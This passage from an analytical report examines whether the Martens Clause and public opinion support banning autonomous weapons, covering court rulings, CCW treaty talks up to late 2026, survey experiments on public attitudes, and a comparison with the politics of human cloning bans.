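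The Court also considered decades of General Assembly resolutions, supported by most of the world's governments, that declared the use of nuclear weapons illegal. The judges found that the resolutions showed deep concern but did not establish a customary rule, because many states had voted against them or abstained.

Three of the dissenting judges would have declared nuclear weapons unlawful in all circumstances. One of them, Mohamed Shahabuddeen of Guyana, argued that the clause's principles stay the same while their practical effect changes with the methods of war and with what the international community will tolerate, so they could permit a weapon in one age and forbid it in another. He looked for the public conscience in authoritative sources such as Assembly resolutions. Christopher Weeramantry of Sri Lanka also gave some weight to the views of ordinary people. Campaigners had delivered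 millions of signatures against nuclear weapons to the Court, and he considered them legally relevant evidence of world opinion.

On Shahabuddeen's account, a change in what people tolerate can make a weapon unlawful. A later change can therefore make it lawful again, which is a problem for anyone who wants a permanent ban.

Other judges have praised the clause and then decided cases on different grounds. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg tried managers of the Krupp steel company for plunder and forced labour. It called the clause "much more than a pious declaration", but added that it hardly needed such general principles because specific Hague rules already forbade the plunder. A Tokyo court ruled in 1963 that the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had been illegal, mainly because they were indiscriminate attacks on undefended cities and caused needless suffering. In 2000 the UN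 tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, with Cassese presiding, used the clause to help establish that armies may not attack civilians in reprisal, even though state practice was thin. But the judgment expressly denied that humanity and conscience had become independent sources of law.

No court appears to have declared a weapon unlawful on the Martens Clause alone.

### The case against autonomous weapons

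*Heed the Call*, by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, remains the most thorough attempt to apply the clause to AI. It argues against weapons that select and attack people without meaningful human control.

The first step in the argument is to show that the clause applies. Existing law has general standards for every weapon. Armies must be able to aim it at soldiers and not civilians, and the expected civilian losses must not be excessive compared with the military gain. But no rules were written for machines that decide for themselves when to use force, and the drafters of the Geneva Conventions could not have foreseen them. On this argument, existing law doesn't cover the case.

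The American military lawyer Michael Schmitt disputes this step. He regards the clause as a fail-safe for real gaps, and argues that with so much treaty law now in force, a weapon that complied with all of it would be unlikely to violate the clause. Whether there is a gap depends on how specific a rule must be to cover a case, since the strictest standard would leave every new weapon in a gap and a loose one would leave none.

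Human Rights Watch and the clinic then apply the test of humanity. They argue that people treat one another humanely because they feel compassion and can judge a situation in context, and that a machine can do neither. They also argue that respect for life requires armies to kill as little as possible, which again takes judgment, and that most people have an innate resistance to killing that a machine wouldn't share.

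These are mostly predictions about how the weapons would behave, so evidence could refute them. A machine lacks compassion, but it also lacks the fear and anger that lead soldiers to kill civilians, so it might kill fewer of them. Some of the argument is already out of date. It is about "pre-programmed algorithms" that cope badly with complicated situations, which is a poor description of AI systems in 2026, because they learn from data.

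Their argument about dignity is different because better engineering would not answer it. They contend that even a machine that protected life adequately could not appreciate what a human life is worth, and would reduce the people it killed to objects. A person decides to launch a cruise missile at a particular target, so the argument doesn't rule out cruise missiles, even though they can't appreciate the worth of a life either. Landmines are a closer comparison, since nobody decides whom they will kill, and most countries have banned the anti-personnel kind. The dignity argument therefore passes Ronald Dworkin's test of consistency for moral convictions, at least for people who also oppose landmines.

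The authors turn last to public conscience, whose dictates they define as moral guidelines based on a knowledge of right and wrong. They look for these guidelines in the opinions of the public and governments. They cite surveys in which most people opposed the weapons, along with open letters from scientists, religious leaders and technology companies. By July 2018, 26 states supported a pre-emptive ban and more than 100 had called for some legally binding instrument. Almost every government that spoke at a meeting in Geneva that April stressed the need for human control over the use of force.

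They infer from that last fact that the public conscience is strongly against autonomous weapons, because requiring human control is "effectively equivalent" to banning weapons that lack it. This is the weakest step in the argument. Governments could easily endorse human control partly because they had not agreed on what it meant. One government might require an officer to approve each shot, while another might only require an officer to choose the area and hours in which a machine could search for targets.

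The paper concludes that states should ban the development, production and use of the weapons. It argues that limiting where armies may use them would not be enough, because the weapons would still reach people with little regard for the law and would violate a target's dignity wherever the attack took place. But if the broad reading of the clause were secure, the weapons would already be unlawful and a treaty would only remove doubt. In practice, the paper uses the clause as a reason for governments to make new law. History supports this more modest use. Concern for humanity and public conscience has achieved less in court than in diplomacy, where, as the ICRC pointed out in 2018, it has led states to negotiate treaties against particular weapons.

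### Whose conscience?

*Heed the Call* draws on the views of the public, experts and governments, and Sparrow objects to relying on the first two. He argues that the relevant public would have to be the whole world, and that nobody has a reliable way to find out what most of humanity thinks about anything. Survey answers change with the wording of the question. Few people know much about these weapons, which were still mostly hypothetical when he wrote, and public opinion can shift so fast that, if it determined the law, nobody could say what the law was at a given moment.

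Human Rights Watch and the clinic think that experts' statements reflect the public conscience better than surveys do, because experts have considered the issue in more depth. Sparrow replies that experts on the ethics of new weapons tend to be citizens of the powerful countries building them, and are often close to the military. This objection applies less to the robotics researchers and religious leaders cited in *Heed the Call*, but people who sign open letters are self-selected, which weakens their statements as evidence in a different way.

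Governments' votes are on record, which is presumably why Shahabuddeen preferred Assembly resolutions to petitions. But in the Assembly, Nauru's vote counts as much as India's, and many governments don't represent their citizens.

Sparrow's solution is to distinguish "the conscience of the public", which is just a sum of opinions, from "the public conscience", which is what people conclude after open and inclusive debate. In such a debate people must give reasons to persuade others, and he thinks this draws them away from narrow self-interest. On this basis he supports a broader interpretation of the clause. He opposes autonomous weapons himself but doesn't claim that such a debate has already condemned them.

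His proposal addresses the worst defects of polling and shows how unease could become a basis for law, but it is harder to see how a court would use it. A judge would need to know whether the debate had been open enough and whether it had finished, and no institution has the authority to announce the result. Such deliberation can guide treaty writers, who are free to act before the debate is finished, but it is much less useful to a judge deciding whether a weapon was already illegal last year.

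### Why states could agree on blinding lasers

Campaigners have a good precedent for seeking a ban by treaty. In 1995 governments banned laser weapons designed to blind people, before any army was known to have used them in that way. The ban is a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty to which states add a separate protocol for each type of weapon. During the preparations, at an ICRC meeting in 1991, the ICRC lawyer Louise Doswald-Beck argued that decisions to restrict a weapon should take particular account of the criteria in the Martens Clause.

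Revulsion at deliberate blinding was real, but practical factors made agreement possible. Doctors could describe the injury exactly, and the drafters used an ordinary eye test to define it as vision worse than 20/200, measured with both eyes open, with no prospect of recovery. Armies also gave up very little. The protocol forbids them to use or transfer lasers *specifically designed* to blind people permanently, but they may still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and disable enemy sensors, even if someone loses their sight by accident. The United States had its own reason to drop its earlier opposition, because a Chinese company had begun to offer a portable blinding laser for export and American soldiers were likely to be among the victims.

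The result is a narrow ban on use that doesn't cover development or production. *Heed the Call* calls for prohibiting both for autonomous weapons. The narrow ban had 111 parties by May 2026, according to the Japanese report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

Autonomous weapons lack most of these advantages. They cause no distinctive injury, and an inspector can't tell by looking at a drone whether its software will wait for a human command. Most importantly, armies want them more than they wanted blinding lasers, because an autonomous drone can complete its attack after the enemy has jammed its radio link.

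An older precedent is less encouraging. The 1899 conference that produced the Martens Clause also banned dropping explosives from balloons for five years. William Crozier, an American delegate, had argued for the time limit. He reasoned that balloons were too inaccurate to be humane, but that better aircraft might one day hit military targets and spare everyone else. Governments had accepted the ban when air power was of little use to them. When it came up for renewal in 1907, Germany, France and several other powers stayed out, and both sides bombed cities in the First World War.

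### The treaty talks at the end of 2026

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the same convention that produced the laser protocol. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. In 2023 the parties told a group of government experts to draft "elements" of an instrument, but left open whether it would be binding. Two years later Brazil announced on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and by September 2026 more than 70 countries agreed, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

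That month the experts finished their text, which Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. It covers weapons that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention, but not attacks whose planner chooses the specific target and the timing. Under the text, armies should keep the weapons under responsible human command, limit the types of target, the area and the duration, and be able to switch them off where feasible, and responsibility can't pass to a machine.

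All this describes careful use. According to 日本時事新聞, the ICRC complained that the experts had mostly restated general principles and had not agreed on any prohibition. It wanted bans on autonomous weapons aimed at people and on those whose behaviour nobody can predict. The second ban had wide support, but the final text omitted it. The dignity argument applies most directly to weapons aimed at people, and moral objection has not yet produced even a non-binding rule against them.

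The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in November 2026. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting treaty negotiations and asked the delegates for "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Deen's *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed to negotiate a new protocol, with a draft ready within a year. The United States wanted a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029. It argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits and that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Russia maintained existing law was adequate.

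The delegates agreed to two more years of expert meetings. The experts are to draw up an instrument by 2028 and recommend whether it should be binding, but their mandate doesn't include the word "negotiate". This is some progress, since they will now write a whole instrument rather than just its elements. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that others might see it less positively. The ICRC (2026) regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate for binding rules. Max Tegmark, whose institute organised the superintelligence statement, complained that states had agreed to keep talking "while these weapons enable atrocities".

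Most governments wanted more. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument, or at least open to negotiating one. In the General Assembly, where a majority is enough, the gap between the many and the powerful is easier to see:

| Vote on autonomous weapons | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
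| General Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 |

The 2024 figures come from Human Rights Watch's *killer robots un vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024), the 2025 figures from the record of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), and the 2026 figures from 日本時事新聞. The First Committee handles disarmament and votes before the full Assembly does. The three resolutions differ in wording, so small changes in the totals mean little. But the United States, which neither opposed the 2024 resolution nor abstained, voted against the 2026 resolution alongside Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus, while China abstained.

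If public conscience means what most governments will vote for, the votes of 163 states are strong evidence of it. But those states voted for negotiations, not a ban. The nuclear weapons opinion also suggests that a court would not treat even a direct condemnation as binding law while major military powers rejected it.

The majority could negotiate its own treaty, as a group of states did for anti-personnel mines in 1997. The preamble to that treaty credits the role of public conscience. The United States, Russia and China never joined it, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving, because they feared a Russian attack and wanted the option of using mines again. A treaty on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure, because its members would have given up a weapon that their most dangerous neighbours had kept. Activists say that armies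 in a few places have already used drones that can choose their own targets.

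## How firm is public opposition to autonomous weapons?

Campaigners who say that autonomous weapons offend the public conscience usually cite polls, and in most polls more people oppose the weapons than support them. But people who oppose a weapon at first can accept it once they learn that it saves lives. The case for banning it in advance is stronger if they would still oppose it after learning this. Performance-based objections weaken as the machines become safer, better or cheaper, but principled objections do not. Researchers have argued since 2013 about how much of the opposition is principled and how to find out.

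### Counting the opponents

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, wanted to check Human Rights Watch's claim that the public found autonomous weapons repugnant. In May 2013 the polling company YouGov asked 1,000 Americans for her how they felt about military technology that could take people out of the decision to kill. The university reported in *Survey shows widespread public opposition to 'killer robots'* (2013) that 55% of the sample were opposed, including 39% who were strongly opposed. About a quarter were in favour, and the rest weren't sure.

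Critics had accused campaigners of using the phrase "killer robots" to scare people, so Carpenter randomly assigned respondents to read about either stopping killer robots or banning fully autonomous weapons. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly, and she concluded that people were "not simply scared of the label". If she split the sample evenly, a difference of five or six percentage points could have gone undetected, but an effect that small couldn't explain why opponents outnumbered supporters two to one.

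She also asked people to give their reasons in their own words. Some opponents worried about what the weapons might do, such as malfunction, fail to tell civilians from fighters or help dictators. Others objected that a machine has no moral conscience, which better engineering might not change. Supporters mostly hoped to save American lives, and according to Good Authority, few mentioned foreign civilians. Opposition was higher among active-duty troops, at 73%, but fewer than one American adult in a hundred is on active duty, so a sample of 1,000 can't have included many.

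The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which Human Rights Watch helped to found, then paid the polling company Ipsos to survey people in 26 countries in December 2018. Ipsos explained that the weapons would choose and attack targets without human intervention, and asked people how they felt about their use in war. In the results, which Human Rights Watch published in 2019, 61% were opposed, 22% were not and 17% were unsure. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021) gives almost the same figures for 28 countries in December 2020, with 62% opposed.

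Ipsos also showed the opponents a list of concerns. In 2018, 66% of them chose the statement that the weapons would "cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill", and 54% said the weapons would be unaccountable. Campaigners can fairly cite the 66% as evidence of moral objection, but opponents were only 61% of those polled, so about 40% of everyone polled chose that statement. Some of them may not have held that principle before they saw it on the list.

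The worldwide totals also hide large swings within countries. Between January 2017 and December 2018, opposition rose by 24 points in China, to 60%, and by 21 points in Turkey, to 78%, while in Russia it fell by 10 points, to 59%. Ipsos polled 500 to 1,000 people in each country, so a 24-point swing is very unlikely to be due to chance alone. Chinese opinion may really have changed that much in two years, but Ipsos had also revised the question slightly, and the people who answered may have differed in ways that mattered. None of these explanations suggests that the country has a settled moral view.

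### When the weapons have something to offer

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, thought that questions like Carpenter's asked for opinions without giving enough context. *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (Horowitz, 2016) describes an experiment in which he asked one group of Americans a similar question without any context and gave other groups context about military effectiveness and the protection of American troops first. For instance, some people read that autonomous weapons worked better than the alternatives, and others read that they worked no better.

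When Horowitz asked people about autonomous weapons without giving any context, they tended to oppose them, as respondents had in Carpenter's survey. Opposition weakened when the weapons were described as protecting troops or outperforming the alternatives. Horowitz concluded that opposition was "contextual" and that it was too early to say the weapons violated the public conscience.

Horowitz called these contexts frames, but unlike Carpenter's two labels, they give people new information. A framing effect is a change in expressed opinion caused by a question's wording or context when its substance stays the same. People who learn that a weapon will save soldiers have a new fact to consider, so they may have changed their minds for a good reason. Horowitz later described something closer to a true framing effect in a lecture that The Colgate Maroon-News covered in *Public Attitude Toward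 Autonomous Weapons Systems*. He said people were more likely to support using the weapons when the question was about costs and benefits than when it was about morality, even if they had read that the weapons would be less effective than human forces.

Carpenter welcomed the attempt to repeat her work but thought Horowitz had drawn the wrong conclusion. In her view, he had measured when people will go against their consciences for practical reasons, not what they believe is right. She compared this with polling on torture. Pollsters can raise support for torture by describing a ticking bomb and assuming that torture will find it, but she pointed out that most Americans opposed torture throughout George W. Bush's presidency. A conscience is supposed to restrain people when they have something to gain. She also complained that Horowitz had tested only attractive scenarios, none in which the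 weapons ran out of control or slaughtered civilians.

Horowitz answered that he had never claimed to measure the public conscience. He had left out scenarios in which the weapons performed worse because Carpenter had already shown that people opposed them, and he wanted to know whether people would still object after hearing favorable information about the weapons. He also argued that a question without context isn't neutral. A pacifist, for example, will reject autonomous weapons just because they are weapons. Many people know so little about the subject that they may make up an opinion on the spot, and they may be unable to put their moral attitudes into words. In real politics, governments and campaigners will supply context anyway.

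In a comment below his reply, Carpenter wrote that his questions had asked people to "turn their consciences off long enough to answer". But she agreed that polls are a crude way to gauge the public conscience, and that researchers needed evidence from outside the United States.

Carpenter was right that people can give in to an advantage and still have a moral objection. Someone who would lie to protect a friend can still believe that lying is wrong. But her argument makes it very hard to disprove that the public conscience opposes autonomous weapons, because she can attribute people's opposition to conscience and any later acceptance to temptation. A fairer test would offer people a *moral* reason to accept the weapons, such as protecting civilians, which Carpenter herself accepted as a moral argument.

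### Fewer dead civilians

*Algorithmic Aversion?*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, reports a test of this kind, run on 999 Americans in June 2022. Participants read about a UN-mandated multinational force fighting the Boko Haram insurgency in Nigeria. Its commander wanted to strike a suspected training camp in a village. He could send a drone whose human pilot would choose the target, or an autonomous drone whose software would choose it. Neither option would endanger his own troops, but civilians might die if the drone mistook them for insurgents.

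The researchers randomly divided the participants into five groups. The control group read nothing about the two drones' accuracy. One group read that both drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents, and another read the same, plus an assurance that officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths. The last two groups read that the piloted drone was more likely to make this mistake, by a modest margin in one group and a large margin in the other.

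Only 7% of the control group chose the autonomous drone. The odds of choosing it were about twice as high among people told that the risks were equal, though that result did not hold up in all of the researchers' checks. Among those told the piloted drone was modestly more dangerous to civilians, the odds were ten times higher than at equal risk. These ratios imply that about 13% chose the autonomous drone at equal risk and about 60% when it was somewhat safer. Describing it as much safer had no significant further effect. By the same arithmetic, about a third of those told that the piloted drone was considerably more likely to kill civilians by mistake still wanted a human pilot.

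Carpenter's objection to Horowitz doesn't apply here, because switching brought no benefit to American soldiers. People switched because of a fact about the safety of foreign villagers. For most of them, concern for civilians seems to have counted in favour of the machine.

This doesn't mean that 60% of Americans would support autonomous weapons, because participants who wanted neither drone had to pick one anyway. Some who chose the autonomous drone may have preferred no strike at all. Researchers call it a choice-set effect when support for an option changes with the alternatives offered. The autonomous drone looks good next to a less accurate piloted one, but a government deciding whether to join a treaty has more than two options.

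Much of the original aversion seems to have come from a belief that the autonomous drone would make more mistakes. When the researchers asked another 300 Americans how likely each drone was to misidentify its target, the average guess was about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. Those who thought the risks were about equal still tended to prefer the piloted drone, so expected mistakes can't be the whole explanation.

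People's own explanations support this reading. In the control group, most of those who chose the piloted drone said a human would be less likely to hit the wrong people. In a 2020 Ipsos survey, by contrast, 66% of opponents chose the moral objection from a list, and only 42% chose technical malfunctions. The two groups answered different questions, but the difference in their answers is a reason to be cautious about the 66%. Opponents may agree with a moral principle when they see it listed, even if it isn't the first concern that comes to mind.

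The assurance that officers would be held responsible made no detectable difference. Only eight of the 216 people in the control group mentioned responsibility. In another survey of 1,037 Americans, 57% said it would be harder to hold anyone legally accountable for deaths caused by an autonomous drone, but they were no less likely than the other respondents to choose the autonomous drone.

In the survey of 1,037 people, 71% saw no difference in dignity between dying by a piloted drone and dying by an autonomous one. No participant in the main experiment used the word "dignity" when explaining a choice. *Heed the Call*, by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's clinic, had argued that a machine violates the dignity of the people it kills by reducing them to objects. A poll can't settle whether a killing violates someone's dignity, but these findings make the argument poor evidence of the public's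 conscience.

Some people did object on principle. In the same survey, 41% thought it was less ethical for a computer program to kill someone than for a human pilot to do it. One participant in the experiment wrote that killing "needs to be done by human hands".

A month later, the researchers surveyed 836 of the original participants again to measure their concern for dignity. They asked, for example, whether only humans should be allowed to kill other humans, and whether an automatic execution machine would violate a prisoner's dignity. Participants with higher scores had been less likely to choose the autonomous drone, but this link was not statistically significant in the groups that had read that the drone was safer for civilians. Even people who worried about undignified killing often seem to have put that worry aside when the drone would make fewer mistakes.

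*Mind over Metal*, a 2026 study by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, tested whether Americans' views are unusual and whether people approve of almost anything aimed at terrorists. The researchers ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, and varied whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to Peace Research Center Prague's summary, *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about the risk of hitting the wrong target had similar effects in all four countries, and the type of enemy had no significant effect. Support was higher in China than elsewhere.

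People in these four very different countries are all willing to change their answer when the risk changes. This suggests that they share a concern about mistaken killing more than a rule against machines that kill.

### The people who would not change their minds

Averages can't show who would stay opposed. In *Morally opposed?*, Horowitz and Maxey (2026) tried to identify those people by asking whether someone holds their view as a moral conviction or only as a preference, and whether they are concerned about something inherent in the weapon or about its results. The answers combine into four types of reasoning, and Horowitz and Maxey argue that the type affects how stable an opinion will be.

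People can hold a strong moral conviction about war without firmly opposing autonomous weapons. Someone convinced that armies must not kill civilians will oppose an inaccurate autonomous weapon but may, for the same reason, demand an accurate one. Only people who think it inherently wrong for a machine to decide to kill have a moral reason to oppose both.

Horowitz and Maxey tested the scheme in two large American surveys and found that moral conviction was common, that opponents had varied reasons, and that some attitudes depended on results, especially the protection of civilians. The data are probably older than the article's date suggests, because Horowitz and Maxey (2020), a draft, already used two waves of the same survey series. Most respondents therefore probably answered before the full-scale war in Ukraine made armed drones common in the news.

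*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a more recent survey, which Ipsos conducted for the study between January and March 2026. It covered 9,000 people, 1,000 in each of nine countries. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The uses ranged from studying satellite pictures to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. To measure principled opposition separately, the researchers asked whether people agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, that autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms, and that using them is morally unacceptable.

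Principled opposition barely predicted people's average support for the six military uses of AI. With other attitudes held constant, each extra point of opposition was associated with a change of −0.01 in support, which is indistinguishable from zero, while each extra point of belief that AI benefits society was associated with an increase of 0.45. People seem to judge most military AI largely by what they think of AI in general.

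In an unplanned analysis of only the fully autonomous system, however, the researchers found that principled opposition did predict lower support, with a standardised coefficient of −0.17. They appear to have standardised the attitudes but not the ratings. If so, someone whose principled opposition was one standard deviation above average rated the system about 0.17 points lower on the seven-point scale. This effect is weak compared with the 0.74 points for belief in AI's benefits.

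The contrast gives campaigners some support, because it suggests that people object morally to machines that kill on their own and not to armies using computers in general. The autonomous system was also the least popular of the six uses in every country. If public feeling supports any prohibition, it is a narrow one that would still allow the satellite analysis and the evacuation planning.

Even so, people did not reject the autonomous system outright. In eight of the nine countries, the average answer leaned slightly or clearly towards calling it appropriate, although many people there had also agreed that machines should *never* make such decisions alone. The paper puts the midpoint of the scale at 3.5, but the correct figure is 4, which also fits its statement that only Britain's average, 3.89, fell below the midpoint. The table gives the average answers to both questions, each on a scale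 from 1 to 7.

| Country | Machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control (agreement) | Defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention (appropriateness) |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 6.13 | 3.89 |
| Germany | 6.17 | 4.15 |
| Finland | 6.12 | 4.22 |
| United States | 6.05 | 4.31 |
| France | 6.12 | 4.42 |
| Italy | 6.14 | 4.65 |
| Spain | 6.09 | 4.87 |
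| China | 5.49 | 4.98 |
| Taiwan | 5.71 | 5.06 |

The system's description may explain part of the gap. The system is defensive, and "enemy units" could mean tanks or other drones, so some people may not have pictured a machine killing anyone. The researchers expect that an offensive weapon would have drawn more principled opposition. The ratings also leave out people who felt unable to judge. In France, 28.5% of respondents said they couldn't judge any of the six uses, compared with 6.6% in China. People with stronger principled objections were more likely to give no rating at all, so the averages in the right-hand column are probably a little too high.

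Another explanation is that people agree with "never" in a survey without meaning it literally. There is some evidence for this in the same questionnaire. Respondents in Taiwan gave an average score of 5.48 to the statement that military force is never justified, and 5.31 to the statement that Taiwan should do everything in its power, including using military force, to prevent attacks by expansionist states. Presumably many people agreed with both. They may have meant that force is terrible but that they would use it if they had to, and people may well feel the same way about machines that kill.

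People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, contrary to what Jungherr and colleagues had expected. One possible reason is that people who think AI is powerful and dangerous don't want their own country to be without it. The researchers connect this with earlier work on foreign threats, including *AI on the Battlefield?* (2025), which drew on a survey of 2,500 Americans. Horowitz similarly said in his lecture that moral qualms "go away" once people hear that their country's adversaries are already deploying the weapons. If he is right, opposition will be weakest when a rival has just fielded them and a government is deciding whether to follow.

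### What a dictate would have to survive

The word "dictate" suggests a command that people accept even when obeying it means giving something up. The surveys support a more modest claim, that when people know nothing about how well the weapons perform, most prefer a human to make the decision to kill. That preference has appeared in different countries and with different questions, and it is strong enough to serve as a presumption. Armies that want to remove the human should have to justify doing so, and the lack of a treaty forbidding it is not enough.

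Nobody has a good estimate of how many people would oppose autonomous weapons no matter what they had to give up. The 40% in the Ipsos poll who said such weapons cross a moral line didn't have to weigh that objection against anything. The third or so of Americans who kept the human pilot even at the largest loss of accuracy did face a tradeoff, but some of them may not have believed the accuracy figures they read. Both results suggest that firm opponents are a substantial minority.

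The fact that opinion shifts under pressure can also be a reason to legislate early. People often make rules when they are calm because they expect to be tempted later, and a ban on torture is useful precisely when an interrogator thinks he has found an exception. Horowitz, who took no position on a ban, acknowledged that the public conscience might not be evident when a society decides whether to use the weapons. A treaty could hold governments to the earlier, calmer judgment when they fear for their troops or fear a rival.

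That argument fails if the weapons turn out to protect civilians. Someone who changes their mind because a machine would kill fewer bystanders has not given in to temptation, and a law that overrode their new judgment would hardly express their conscience. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka warn that public support for a ban might not last if machines become better than people at telling civilians from fighters. They advise campaigners to combine the argument about accidents with the moral objection that automated killing is wrong in itself.

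But participants in their experiment were told to take the accuracy figures as fact. In a war, the figures would come from the army using the weapon or the company selling it, and people would have to decide whether to believe them. So the evidence fits a moratorium better than a permanent ban. Under the moratorium, governments would prohibit machines that choose human targets, and could lift the prohibition only if independent investigators showed that the machines harmed fewer civilians than human soldiers do. That condition would not satisfy the person who wrote that killing needs human hands, because that objection does not depend on accuracy.

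## What did the bans on human cloning rest on, and have they held?

Lawmakers dealing with human cloning also had to choose between a moratorium and a permanent ban. Before anyone could clone a baby, almost everyone opposed doing it, and official bodies recommended both options.

To clone a person, a scientist would replace the nucleus of a human egg with one from the person's body cells and stimulate the egg to divide. The embryo would have almost exactly that person's genes. In reproductive cloning, a doctor would then transfer the embryo to a woman's uterus in the hope of a birth. In research cloning, often called therapeutic cloning, scientists instead take the embryo apart after a few days to collect stem cells, which might grow into tissue that the donor's body wouldn't reject. Langlois (2017), in *The global governance of human cloning*, points out that for people who think human life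 begins at fertilisation, research cloning is reproductive too.

In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from a cell of an adult sheep. Within days President Bill Clinton barred federal funding for attempts to clone a person and gave the National Bioethics Advisory Commission ninety days to advise him.

### From safety to dignity

The commission relied mainly on the danger to the child. In *Recommendations of the Commission*, a chapter of its 1997 report, it called any attempt to create a child by cloning morally unacceptable "at this time". Its members agreed on this because the technique wasn't safe. They did not settle the deeper objections. Some religious thinkers considered cloning a child intrinsically wrong, while others would have allowed it in some circumstances under strict regulation. The commission therefore asked Congress for a ban,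 to be reviewed after three to five years.

It also put the burden of proof on those who wanted a ban. Cloning might be some people's way of having a child, so the state should limit it only if the benefits to society clearly outweighed the value of leaving the choice private. A high risk of injury to the child easily met that standard. Clinton announced a bill on the day he received the report (*Remarks Announcing Proposed Human Cloning Prohibition Legislation*, 1997). A draft bill in the files of his Domestic Policy Council required the commission to advise, within four and a half years, whether to keep the ban.

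Seven months later, European governments based their ban on a different ground. The Council of Europe's *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* (1998) prohibits any attempt to create a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead. The governments' main reason was that deliberately creating such a person treats human beings as instruments and violates their dignity, with medical, psychological and social difficulties as a secondary reason. The protocol has no end date, though a country can withdraw from it.

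The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Additional Protocol to the Convention* (1998) says that the wrong lies in copying someone on purpose, so identical twins are no affront to dignity. It rejects cloning even when nobody is using the cloned child as an instrument. This is a principled objection, since better technique wouldn't answer it. But part of the argument is a prediction that people whose genes are a matter of chance will probably be freer than people whose genes someone else chose, which couldn't be tested because there were no cloned people.

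In the United States, the President's Council on Bioethics, a new advisory body under George W. Bush, combined the two grounds. Its chairman, Leon Kass, had argued that repugnance is evidence of wrong. In *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002), the council reported that more than 90% of attempts to start a cloned pregnancy in animals had failed, and that many of the surviving animals were deformed or disabled. The earlier commission had treated this as a problem that research might solve, but the council argued that finding out whether cloning was safe for people would require experimenting on children, which would be unethical.

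Dean Ball later raised the same difficulty about superintelligence, but as a reason to reject a conditional ban rather than, as the council had argued, to adopt a permanent one. If nobody can ethically run the safety tests, a conditional ban is effectively permanent, and whether that is acceptable depends on how much people lose by it. People lose little from a ban on cloning babies but could lose a great deal from a ban on building more capable AI.

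The council also thought cloning would be wrong even if it were safe. Besides Kass's earlier worries about the child's identity and about treating children as products, members feared that cloning would encourage eugenics, confuse family relations and change how society regards children. They weighed these concerns differently but unanimously supported a permanent ban. They wanted it soon because acting then might be the "best chance to get a permanent ban on this practice before it occurs".

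### How nearly everyone agreed and Congress passed nothing

By then, Congress had already failed once to pass a ban. In January 1998, Richard Seed, a Chicago physicist, announced that he would open cloning clinics. Within weeks, senators were debating a bill, introduced less than a week earlier, that would have made it a crime to create a cloned human embryo for any purpose.

The Congressional Record's *Human Cloning Prohibition Act* (1998) contains the Senate debate. Connie Mack, a Florida Republican who had had cancer, as had his wife and daughter, said "We are all against human cloning" but asked his colleagues to block the bill. Strom Thurmond, one of the most conservative senators, also opposed bringing it to the floor, because his daughter had diabetes and research cloning might help her. Opponents had letters from 27 Nobel laureates and 71 patient groups and scientific organisations.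 Christopher Bond, the bill's sponsor, answered that once laboratories had cloned embryos, implanting one would be simple and nobody could police it. The motion to take up the bill failed by 42 votes to 54, according to Senate Democrats' *Senate Roll Call Vote #00010*.

The senators agreed that cloning a baby was wrong but disagreed about why, and their reasons determined how much they wanted to ban. If cloning is wrong because of what would happen to the child, the law need only forbid implanting a cloned embryo. But if it is wrong to create human life in order to use it, research cloning is at least as bad as cloning a baby. On that view, a law against implantation alone would make matters worse, because scientists would have to destroy every embryo they cloned. The dispute also became part of the abortion debate. The Guttmacher Institute, which supports abortion rights, warned that a bill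 treating early embryos as full human beings could indirectly challenge legal abortion, and anti-abortion groups strongly supported the bill.

The three possible outcomes were a total ban, a ban on implantation alone, and no law. Opponents of all cloning most wanted a total ban, while supporters of research most wanted a ban on implantation alone. Hardly anyone's first choice was to have no law, but each side preferred that to the other side's ban and was strong enough to block it.

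In July 2001, the House of Representatives defeated an amendment to allow cloning for research, then passed a total ban on human cloning by 265 votes to 162 (Johnson 2001, *Human Cloning*). It passed another total ban by 241 to 155 in February 2003. The Senate passed neither.

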